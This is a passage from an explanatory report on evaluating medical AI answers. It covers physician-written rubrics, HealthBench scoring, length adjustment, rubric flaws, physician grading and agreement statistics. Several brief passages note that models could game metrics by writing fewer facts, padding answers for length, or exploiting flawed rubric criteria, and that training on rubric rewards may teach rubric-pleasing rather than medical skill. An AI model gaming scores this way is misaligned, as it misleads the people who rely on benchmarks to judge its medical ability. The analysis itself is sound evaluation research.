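Min and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model could raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts. Their software lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts, but Huang and colleagues dropped this penalty so that they could compare claim splitters fairly. A fixed minimum doesn't suit medicine, because the best reply to someone with crushing chest pain is short. Recall up to K claims has the same drawback. With K set to 10, a true but useless one-sentence answer about bladders gets an F1 of only 0.18, but so would "Call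 an ambulance now", and adding nine more true sentences about bladders would raise the useless answer's F1 to 1.

To give the one-sentence answer the low mark it deserves, a scorer needs to know that the answer should include a treatment and tell this patient about fever and back pain. Checking whether each sentence is true doesn't reveal these requirements, so someone with medical training has to write them down for each question.

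## Scoring answers with a rubric written by physicians

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, which physicians write in advance. Each criterion describes something an answer should contain or avoid, and has points attached. A grader, usually a judge model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A true statement that meets no criterion earns no points.

Rubrics suit closed-book answers because they can be scored without citations. The physician weighs the evidence once, while writing the criteria, and the grader then applies those criteria to every model's answer.

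### Writing and scoring the criteria

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), practising clinicians each wrote a case from their own specialty and drafted an ideal reply. The team turned each reply into small criteria that didn't overlap, with weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician looked for missing criteria and badly chosen weights.

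A rubric can contain mistakes that only show up when somebody uses it. For *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of models that search the medical literature, Gumus (2026) gave the judge model empty answers, which should meet no criterion. For 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge marked the empty answer as meeting the criterion for refusing to help. Gumus reworded that criterion to require an explicit refusal, and the empty answers then met none of the 745 criteria.

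The usual scoring formula comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025:

> score = points for all the criteria that the answer meets / total of the positive points

Criteria for things an answer should avoid have negative points, so meeting one lowers the score. The bottom of the fraction is the most that an answer can earn. Here is a rubric for the bladder-infection question, applied to the constructed answer:

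| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a first-choice drug with its dose and duration | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about drug allergies or kidney function | +3 | No | 0 |
| Gives warning signs that need urgent care | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Claims that a food or drink cures the infection | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The score is (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10, or 30%. The same text scored 87.5% when a checker counted its true claims. Most of the difference comes from the cranberry sentence, without which the answer would score 70%. The answer also lost 30 percentage points for not asking about allergies or kidney function, an omission that checking its claims could not detect.

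The figure of 30% depends on the weights. If the author had set the penalty at −2, the answer would score 50%. At −8 the total would be below zero, and Gumus's version of the formula would raise it to zero, the same score as an empty answer. Nothing in the medical literature establishes that a false cure should score −4 rather than −8, so a rubric score partly reflects what its author considers important.

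The penalty also works only because the author foresaw the mistake. If the model had written that a hot-water bottle will clear the infection, no criterion would have covered that claim and the answer would have scored 70%. A general criterion such as "makes a false claim about treatment" would cover it, but the grader would then have to check every claim.

The first criterion can also be worded generally or specifically. "A first-choice drug" allows several drugs, but the grader has to know which ones they are. Listing the drugs and durations would make grading easier, but would bring back the unfairness of grading against a single reference answer.

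### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to Warner and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 unique criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and awareness of context, such as whether the user is a patient or a doctor. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound, a technology news site.

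Language models wrote most of the conversations, based on typical situations that physicians listed. Others came from physicians trying to provoke bad answers, or from a set of common Google health searches. Many of the patient messages therefore reflect a model's idea of how patients write, even though physicians wrote the rubrics.

HealthBench has two widely used subsets. HealthBench Consensus scores 3,671 conversations on 34 criteria that several physicians validated, such as whether the model sends an emergency to hospital. HealthBench Hard collects 1,000 conversations on which models did badly. Ismail and colleagues note that the best model in the original 2025 tests scored 60% on the full set and 32% on the Hard subset.

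OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' requests for help with consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Its 525 conversations have 1,135 criteria, about two each, so the verdict on a single criterion can decide most of a conversation's score. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose models' weaknesses, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. A model's score therefore doesn't show what share of its ordinary answers to doctors are good.

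Both benchmarks use a judge model to apply the criteria, and HealthBench's physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion.

OpenAI writes the tests that it uses to advertise its own models, and it uses similar material to develop them. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics that guide its researchers. Work cited by Ismail and colleagues used rubric points directly as a training reward and improved scores on HealthBench. Training of this kind could improve a model's medical ability, or just teach it to give the kinds of answers that physicians' rubrics tend to reward.

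### Longer answers score higher

Rubrics tend to reward length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and the extra text loses no points unless a criterion penalises padding. OpenAI therefore publishes scores adjusted for length. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points in proportion to the excess, and a shorter one gains them.

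OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the scores both ways for a model released that September and for earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Adjustment per 500 characters | GPT-5.5, raw | GPT-5.5, adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, raw | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 points | 57.2 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 points | 58.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
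| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 points | 33.8 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 points | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters an answer runs over 2,000. Astra's answers average 3,185 characters, so the penalty is about 3.5 points, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

On HealthBench, which model leads depends on whether scores are adjusted for answer length. GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points on raw scores, with answers averaging 2,313 characters against Astra's 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 1.8 points. On HealthBench Professional, Astra is well ahead with or without the adjustment, so that result is much more trustworthy.

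The length adjustment is reasonable but rough. Some of the extra text in a longer answer is useful, and a straight-line penalty lowers the score for that text as well as for padding. OpenAI also fitted the line to its own models, so it may not suit models that write differently.

Longer answers also scored higher on another benchmark, Med Evidence Bench. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed replies to the same cases. Scores rose by about 5.8 points for every 1,000 extra characters. HealthBench's length adjustment is 6.0 points per 1,000 characters, but the similarity is partly a coincidence, because the Med Evidence Bench answers were in Chinese, where 1,000 characters hold much more content.

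OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning that the points they still lose reflect noise in the test more than the quality of their answers. The scores fit that view. The best model in 2025 scored 60%, and Astra's raw score more than a year later is 56.9%, though the settings may differ and Astra's shorter answers must explain some of the difference. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, partly because gains on it have predicted gains on the company's other, unpublished tests much better.

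Scores also change with the version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives an adjusted HealthBench Professional score of 54.0 for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that went into ChatGPT that month. The September document lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. A reader who sees only the model's name and one of these scores could easily misjudge the product they use.

### Flaws in the rubrics

Physicians who know the right treatment can still write a criterion that tests for it badly. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for such faults in HealthBench Professional, LiveMedBench and MentalHealthBench (a set of 1,215 mental-health conversations). The fault they tested most thoroughly was bundling, where one criterion contains several requirements.

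The constructed rubric has two bundles. "Recommends a first-choice drug with its dose and duration" pays nothing unless all three parts are there. "Asks about drug allergies or kidney function" pays in full for either question. Suppose another model answers:

> First ask whether she is allergic to nitrofurantoin. If not, she should take it for five days. She needs to be seen urgently if she develops fever or back pain.

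This answer gives no dose, so it earns 0 of the 5 points for treatment. It earns all 3 points for asking about allergies, although it ignores the patient's kidneys. It also earns 2 points for the warning signs, which brings its score to 5 out of 10, or 50%.

Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria, divide its points equally among them, and have the same grader mark the same answers again. In this example, the drug, dose and duration would be worth 1.67 points each, and the questions about allergies and kidneys 1.5 each. The answer would earn 3.33 points for treatment, 1.5 for the allergy question and 2 for the warning signs, a score of 68%.

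Splitting an "all of the following" criterion should raise scores, because answers can now earn part of the points. Splitting an "at least one of the following" criterion should lower them, because one item no longer earns all the points. This difference serves as a control, since scores on both kinds of criteria would fall if the grader had only become stricter between the two rounds.

On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points on the conversations that contained them, depending on the answering model and the grader. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations affected. Both changes were in the predicted direction. Over the whole benchmark, the fall was only 3.1 to 6.0 points and the rise 2.7, because most conversations contain no criteria of a given type.

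Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and compared six models on 512 conversations, using two graders. Scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but neither grader's ranking of the models changed. When they added a seventh model, which had answered fewer of the conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. Bundling is therefore a reason to distrust the exact percentage on a rubric benchmark more than the order of models that are several points apart.

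The effect of splitting criteria varies between benchmarks. On LiveMedBench, no split moved the average by more than about 0.6 points. On MentalHealthBench, splitting usually raised scores, because 53% of its "at least one" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. A model that makes one of several mistakes listed in a penalty loses all the points, and splitting the criterion reduces that loss.

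These results show that the way points are grouped matters, but not that the original grouping was wrong. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a physician may have wanted "all of" or "at least one". In the constructed rubric, giving no points for a treatment without a dose is defensible, because the woman can't act on it safely. Giving full points for asking about either allergies or kidneys is harder to defend, since neither answer can be inferred from the other.

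Measuring how common such flaws are proved much harder. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for eight types of flaw in HealthBench Professional's rubrics. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as bundled, while the lowest of the five figures was 11.4%. For rubrics that a model could exploit to score highly without answering better, the estimates ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The models also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. They agreed much more, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether an answer met a criterion.

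If a flaw counts only when most of the five models flagged it, 11.3% of criteria are bundled and 55.9% are too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. By the same rule, 89.1% of the conversations lack a criterion for something the user's message called for. No clinician has checked these verdicts, so they are best treated as a reason for a human review. The bundling experiment doesn't depend on them, because the researchers worked from HealthBench Professional's own wording, which marks bundles with "at least one of the following" or "all of the following".

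### Credit only above a threshold

Adding up points can give a respectable score to an answer that meets a scattering of minor criteria. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried to prevent this in a set of 2,500 Chinese cases. Each case has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. Above that, the credit for an answer that meets s criteria is:

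> credit = (s − 9) / 21

Meeting 10 of the 30 criteria earns about 5% credit, 15 earns 29%, 20 earns 52%, and all 30 earns 100%. A model's score is its average credit over the cases.

The threshold of ten comes from answers that physicians at leading Chinese hospitals, most of them residents, wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians marked these answers with the same rubrics. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, which the researchers rounded to ten. But the median was 9, so at least half of the answers would score zero under the rule.

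The eleven models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% after the threshold was applied. Most of this difference of about 20 points comes from the scoring formula, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a "coverage gap" in the models. An answer that meets 15 of 30 criteria scores 50% by simple counting and 29% by the formula, so any model that meets 40% to 52% of the criteria will show a gap of about that size.

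The doctors met only 34% of the criteria, fewer than the weakest model. Physicians graded the doctors' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models', but GPT-5.1 was the stricter of the study's two automated graders, so leniency is not an obvious explanation for the models' lead. A likelier explanation is that a list of 30 requirements describes a much fuller answer than a busy doctor would write. Some criteria may also cover details that a good doctor would leave out.

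The researchers had also removed every case on which three screening models scored above 50%, so the low scores were partly due to how they chose the questions.

### When the weightiest criteria are missed

If all criteria in a rubric have equal weight, an answer loses as many points for leaving out a polite closing as for leaving out a drug's dose. Ismail and colleagues weighted their criteria and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases with 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria (weight 1) but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones (weight 5). All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

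Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but their figures support a narrower claim, that the models were much better at presentation than at clinical content. There were only ten trivial criteria, and many of them were probably about style and following instructions, which were criteria the models nearly always met. Among the weightier criteria, the share met did not fall steadily as the weight rose. Gemini, for example, met 27.3% of the criteria with weight 3, 23.8% with weight 4 and 32.4% with weight 5.

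One case also accounts for 33 of the 55 criteria that all three models missed. It concerns a woman with a twin pregnancy, severe asthma and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). In the other four cases, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. The researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, so neither figure measures how often models miss critical points in general.

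The pregnancy case shows how much a score can depend on a physician's view of the right answer. Labetalol, a common drug for high blood pressure in pregnancy, can narrow the airways of people with asthma. All three models ruled it out. The rubric required them to call it a relative contraindication, meaning a drug to use only if the benefit outweighs the risk, and to recommend assessing how severe the asthma was. The researchers argue that obstetricians do weigh the risk, citing a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol intravenously during delivery. The criterion is reasonable, but a model that lost points on it had erred towards caution.

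Other critical criteria reward advice to withhold treatment. In one case, a patient had a ruptured aorta at a hospital without vascular surgeons. The models should have said clearly that nobody should attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped during the transfer, but none did. A benchmark that mainly rewards extra content would probably not detect that kind of failure.

### Linking each criterion to its evidence

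A physician who disagrees with a criterion usually can't find out what it is based on. In Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. Physicians also had to confirm that the passage applied to the patient in the case. The links let a reader see why an answer lost marks, and let the researchers find the affected criteria when a guideline changes, although they haven't yet tried this on a new edition.

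The benchmark has 1,536 questions at three levels, all in Chinese. Ten models took it:

| Level | Questions | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 97.5–99.7% |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A short case with the question and the facts needed | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A complete laboratory report, with the problem unstated | 18.2–44.7% |

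OpenEvidence, a medical system, scored highest on the real-world scenarios. The researchers used it through its website, under different conditions from the other models.

The drop from the top row to the bottom is large, but several things change between the rows. Questions at the first level offer answer options and name the guideline, while those at the other levels require free-text answers and have many criteria each. The researchers say that difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

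The models lost some points for omitting things the prompt hadn't asked for. On the real-world scenarios, they met 77% of the criteria for spotting the relevant information but only 16.5% of those for matching it to evidence. To meet a matching criterion, a model had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion from memory and still lose these points. That doesn't explain the 16.0% for recommending the next step, which looks more like a real weakness. Without physicians' scores for comparison, though, it's hard to say how many of the expected recommendations a doctor would have written down.

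Med Evidence Bench also penalizes serious mistakes more heavily than HealthBench's formula does. Each open-ended question has a list of safety-critical errors, such as altering a test result or giving advice that conflicts with key evidence, and an answer containing any of them scores zero for the whole question. If the cranberry claim were on such a list, the constructed answer would drop from 30% to 0%. The models avoided about 95% of the available penalties on the real-world scenarios. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the answers safe in clinical use, since the list covers only specific mistakes.

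Linking criteria to evidence doesn't remove disagreements between countries' guidelines. Most of the benchmark's sources are Chinese, and the researchers accept that an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have lost marks. But if the constructed answer lost five points for its five-day course under a criterion linked to the NICE guideline, a reader who opened the link would see that two guidelines disagreed.

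## Having physicians grade the answers, and measuring how far they agree

A physician who reads the finished answer can object to anything in it, including mistakes that the writers of a rubric did not foresee. Researchers therefore tend to check cheaper methods against expert grading. But the results depend heavily on how a study organises the grading, and physicians often disagree about the same answer.

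### Setting up a grading study

Google's work on Med-PaLM, a medical model from 2022, is an early example of rating an answer on several scales. Physicians and laypeople judged the answers on clinical correctness, possible harm and empathy, among other things, according to Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Separate ratings are useful for the constructed answer about the bladder infection, because a physician might rate it high for its choice of drug and low for its cranberry claim.

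Researchers have to decide who is qualified to grade. Mwaniki and colleagues, whose questions came from Kenyan nurses, recruited six family physicians who had each practised in Kenya for 10 to 16 years. A specialist from another country might wrongly mark down a treatment that is normal locally. The 23 reviewers for *HealMed* needed medical expertise, as well as fluency in both English and the target language to check translated questions.

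Cost usually determines how many graders rate each answer. Two graders can split evenly on a yes-or-no rating, and a third breaks the tie. But extra graders don't make up for having few questions, because three ratings of one answer aren't three independent observations. *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, which had three evaluators and 20 questions, therefore compared the chatbots question by question.

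Graders also shouldn't know who wrote an answer, and the answers should appear in random order so that one model isn't always first. Both precautions matter most when the tester has an interest in the result. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with two models made by Kocaman's employer, the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs. The paper describes the physicians who graded the answers as external hires in one place and as employees in another. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and the order changed from question to question, which gives some protection against favouritism.

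The scale determines what a grader can express. With a yes-or-no scale, the grader has to decide whether one false sentence makes the whole answer inaccurate. A five-point scale allows a compromise such as 3 or 4, but one physician's 3 may be another's 4. Studies reduce this problem with anchors, which are written descriptions of the points. On *HealMed*'s scale for translations, 1 means severe deficiencies and 5 means no material deficiencies. The experts' average ratings were above 4.7, which leaves little room to tell a good translation from a very good one. A judge model scored the models' medical answers. Experts can also rate how appropriate each possible action is, as they do for NOHARM.

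Pairwise preference avoids differing standards because the grader only chooses the better of two answers, but that answer may still be dangerous. Kocaman added the options "neutral", for answers of similar quality, and "none", for when neither is good enough.

Kocaman reports that doctors preferred the company's smaller model "45% to 92% more often" than GPT-4o. The upper figure matches the result for clinical relevance in summaries, where doctors chose the small model 48% of the time and GPT-4o 25%, which is 92% more often. In these tasks, the model worked from a supplied text. On open-ended questions answered from memory, the small model led by only five points on factuality and did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

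A study also needs a rule for settling disagreements between graders. In the Kenyan study, two physicians rated each answer. If their scores differed by more than a point, they discussed the answer, and if they still disagreed, a third physician decided. If the scores differed by exactly one point, the researchers kept the lower one, which is half a point below the average of the two.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

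Suppose two physicians each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| First physician: not met | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 88 + 2 = 90 answers, so their raw agreement is 0.90. Part of that could be luck, because two people who both say "met" most of the time will often agree even if neither reads the answers. Chance-corrected statistics share one formula:

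> corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each physician gave verdicts at random, but at their usual rate. Here each physician says "met" 93% of the time. By chance, they would both say "met" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of answers and "not met" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so chance agreement is 0.87. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

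Gwet's AC1 assumes that graders guess only on answers that are hard to judge. It estimates the share of hard answers from how evenly the verdicts divide, so few answers count as hard when nearly every verdict is "met". With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "met" verdicts. Here q is 0.93 and observed agreement is 0.90, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

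The same physicians therefore agree poorly by one statistic and very well by the other. Two variations on the example help to explain why:

| Verdicts on 100 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "met" 88, both "not met" 2, split 10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Both "met" 45, both "not met" 45, split 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second physician says "met" every time, the first 93 times | 0.93 | 0 | 0.92 |

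When half the answers pass, the two statistics are identical. They differ when one verdict is rare, because kappa then depends mostly on whether the graders agree about the rare cases. In the first row, both physicians rejected only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them rejected. If the study aims to find bad answers, the low kappa is a valid reason for concern.

When most answers pass, AC1 is better than kappa for judging how repeatable the verdicts are overall, because kappa can be near zero even though the graders rarely disagree. But in the last row, a physician who approves every answer without reading it gets an AC1 of 0.92, slightly higher than the two who read the answers. Neither number is enough alone, and the four counts in the first table are more informative than either.

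In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* (2023), blinded reviewers marked answers as accurate or not. Agreement on ChatGPT's answers was 96.9%, but kappa was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Kappa can fall below zero when graders approve almost everything and never reject the same answer.

When physicians grade answers on a five-point scale, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. Other versions of kappa work for more than two graders.

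Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. If two physicians both believed that cranberry juice clears a bladder infection, they would agree perfectly about the constructed answer and both miss its error. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of answers about mouth ulcers, reports a kappa of 0.855 for its reviewers' safety ratings and adds that such figures measure only how consistent the graders were.

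### Why physicians split on HealthBench answers

OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, and published the individual judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

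That is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question, but it isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement, and only 48% on one type of borderline case.

Because 77% of all HealthBench verdicts were "met", some of the agreement would have happened by chance. Correcting the published figures for this gives a kappa of about 0.36 and an AC1 of about 0.65, if every case is treated as having two graders, as 94.1% do.

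Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts, a measure of how much they differ from one another, among possible sources. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The researchers also identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

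Disagreement between physicians about the same case makes up roughly 60% of the total variance, by far the largest part. This estimate comes from the disagreement rate, because the variance within cases is half that rate when two people grade each case. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% to noise specific to each case, meaning that a physician reacts in a particular way to a particular answer or would decide differently on another day. That overstates the noise because their statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

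Disagreement between physicians is also hard to predict. The researchers found no effect when physicians graded answers in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received. Features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing, and a numerical representation of the text's meaning did no better than guessing.

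The clearest clue comes from labels that physicians had separately attached to some of the conversations, covering 8,526 cases:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians would split by 2.55. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds were 0.28/0.72 with these problems, compared with 0.132/0.868 without them. Real medical uncertainty multiplied the odds by 1.01, which is no detectable effect.

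Physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer. For example, two physicians who know how little evidence there is on cranberry juice should both reject the claim that it will clear a urinary tract infection. They are more likely to disagree about whether an answer should have asked about the patient's kidney function. Adding "her kidney function is normal and she has no allergies" to the question would remove that dispute.

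Better wording would only partly reduce disagreement among physicians. The labels explained about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no recorded uncertainty.

The 22.5% split rate between physicians limits how often any grader can agree with them individually. When two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, so even the best possible grader would match only about 89% of individual verdicts (100 − 22.5/2).

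Disagreement between physicians also makes lost marks less reliable. In about 11% of cases, a first physician would say "met" and a second "not met", and in another 11% the reverse. Since only 23% of verdicts are "not met", the second physician would disagree with about half of them, but with only about 15% of the "met" verdicts. A model that satisfied one physician on every criterion would therefore probably lose some marks if another physician graded the same answers.

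The ceiling varies because physicians agree more about clearly good answers than about borderline ones. Averages over thousands of cases are steadier than single verdicts, since the physicians differ little in overall strictness. Their disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for small tests and for claims that a particular answer failed.

No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Kocaman's method checks for this by having doctors grade the same questions again after two weeks without seeing their first verdicts. If physicians often contradicted themselves on HealthBench, a better rubric could do little about it, but averaging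 over more graders would help.

### An audit that found half the answers problematic

A study's choice of questions and rating scale can matter as much as how well its graders agree. In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in BMJ Open. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, leads with 50%, which combines the two ratings. According to the summary of an Irish Times article, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), a fifth of the answers were highly problematic.

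*Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) describes a study in which researchers put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts from each field rated the 250 answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. They rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, so the failure rate is 49.6% if the middle category counts as a failure and 19.6% if it doesn't.

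The "problematic" category is broad, covering any answer that could plausibly lead a layperson to a treatment that might not work, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters also considered whether an answer was complete and whether it gave unscientific claims as much weight as scientific ones. The constructed answer would probably count as at least somewhat problematic because of its sentence about cranberry.

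The researchers also chose prompts intended to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and Hedrih (2026) gives examples in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. Some are closed questions with a well-established answer, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others are open and carry an assumption. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" implies that some supplements are good for overall health, so the natural reply is a list of them. Open prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

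Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the study, defends this design in *When AI gets health questions wrong*. He argues that a test of real-world risk has to include pressure because people's questions reflect their fears and what they have seen on social media. That is a good reason to ask such questions, but it doesn't make 50% an estimate of how often chatbots give bad health advice. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

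A study that used patients' own requests for medical advice found lower rates of problematic answers than the audit did. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites this study, by Draelos and colleagues, which found that 21.6% to 43.2% of four chatbots' answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. The models and definitions also differed, so the lower rates can't be attributed to question wording alone, and they are still concerning.

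The audit is also a poor guide to current chatbots. Hedrih lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. The release's figure of 29 "highly problematic" answers out of 50 for Grok probably includes the somewhat problematic ones. Otherwise, Grok would account for more than half of the highly problematic answers from all five chatbots, yet the release reports no significant overall difference in quality between them.

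### A panel that preferred the models to the doctors

The Kenyan study points the other way. Mwaniki and colleagues took a sample of 507 clinical scenarios written by nurses and compared answers from five models with answers from Kenyan doctors. The physicians on the panel rated each answer from 1 to 5 in 11 domains, without being told who had written it. Higher scores are better in every domain:

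| Domain | Doctors' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors and the models had different tasks, however. The doctors wrote by hand, typically for 10 to 15 minutes, as if advising a nurse, and could assume the nurse knew the basics. The models' instructions first gave them the role of "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya" and told them to use local guidelines where appropriate. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ran from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers tend to leave out less, so one would expect a large gap in omissions even if both groups had the same medical knowledge.

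The longer answers didn't lose marks for irrelevant content, either because nearly everything the models added was useful or because the physicians didn't mind reading it. A nurse with patients waiting might have scored that domain differently.

Length also weakens the blinding. A physician who has read a few dozen answers can probably guess whether a 1,000-word reply was handwritten by a doctor, and Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have made such guesses.

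The doctors were also fairly junior. More than half of the 51 had less than a year's experience, which the researchers say reflects who does this work in many Kenyan clinics. But before drawing the sample, the researchers discarded 231 answers from doctors that were weak or incomplete, and they left out 15 more that did not fit the nurses' questions. These exclusions should have raised the doctors' scores.

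Weighted kappa between the paired physicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers, depending on the domain, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Nearly all the models' ratings were 4 or 5, which can produce a low kappa even when two graders are rarely more than a point apart. Even so, with kappas this low, readers can have little confidence in the small differences between the five models.

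Keeping the lower of two scores can't explain the whole gap between the models and the doctors, because it accounts for at most half a point and the difference on guidelines is at least 1.4. A similar study in Rwanda, which Mwaniki and colleagues cite, found that models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians. Experienced physicians rated the models' answers more highly, but the study by Mwaniki and colleagues doesn't show whether the doctors who wrote answers knew less or simply wrote less. Researchers could find out by giving both groups the same instructions and word limit, then having nurses as well as physicians rate the answers.

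## Using a language model as the grader, and testing that grader

Physicians don't have time to grade everything that a benchmark produces. Scoring one model on HealthBench requires a verdict on each of more than 48,000 criteria, which would take a physician about 400 hours at 30 seconds per verdict. Many benchmarks with free-text answers therefore use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 health-care studies that did so, all but seven of them from 2025 or early 2026.

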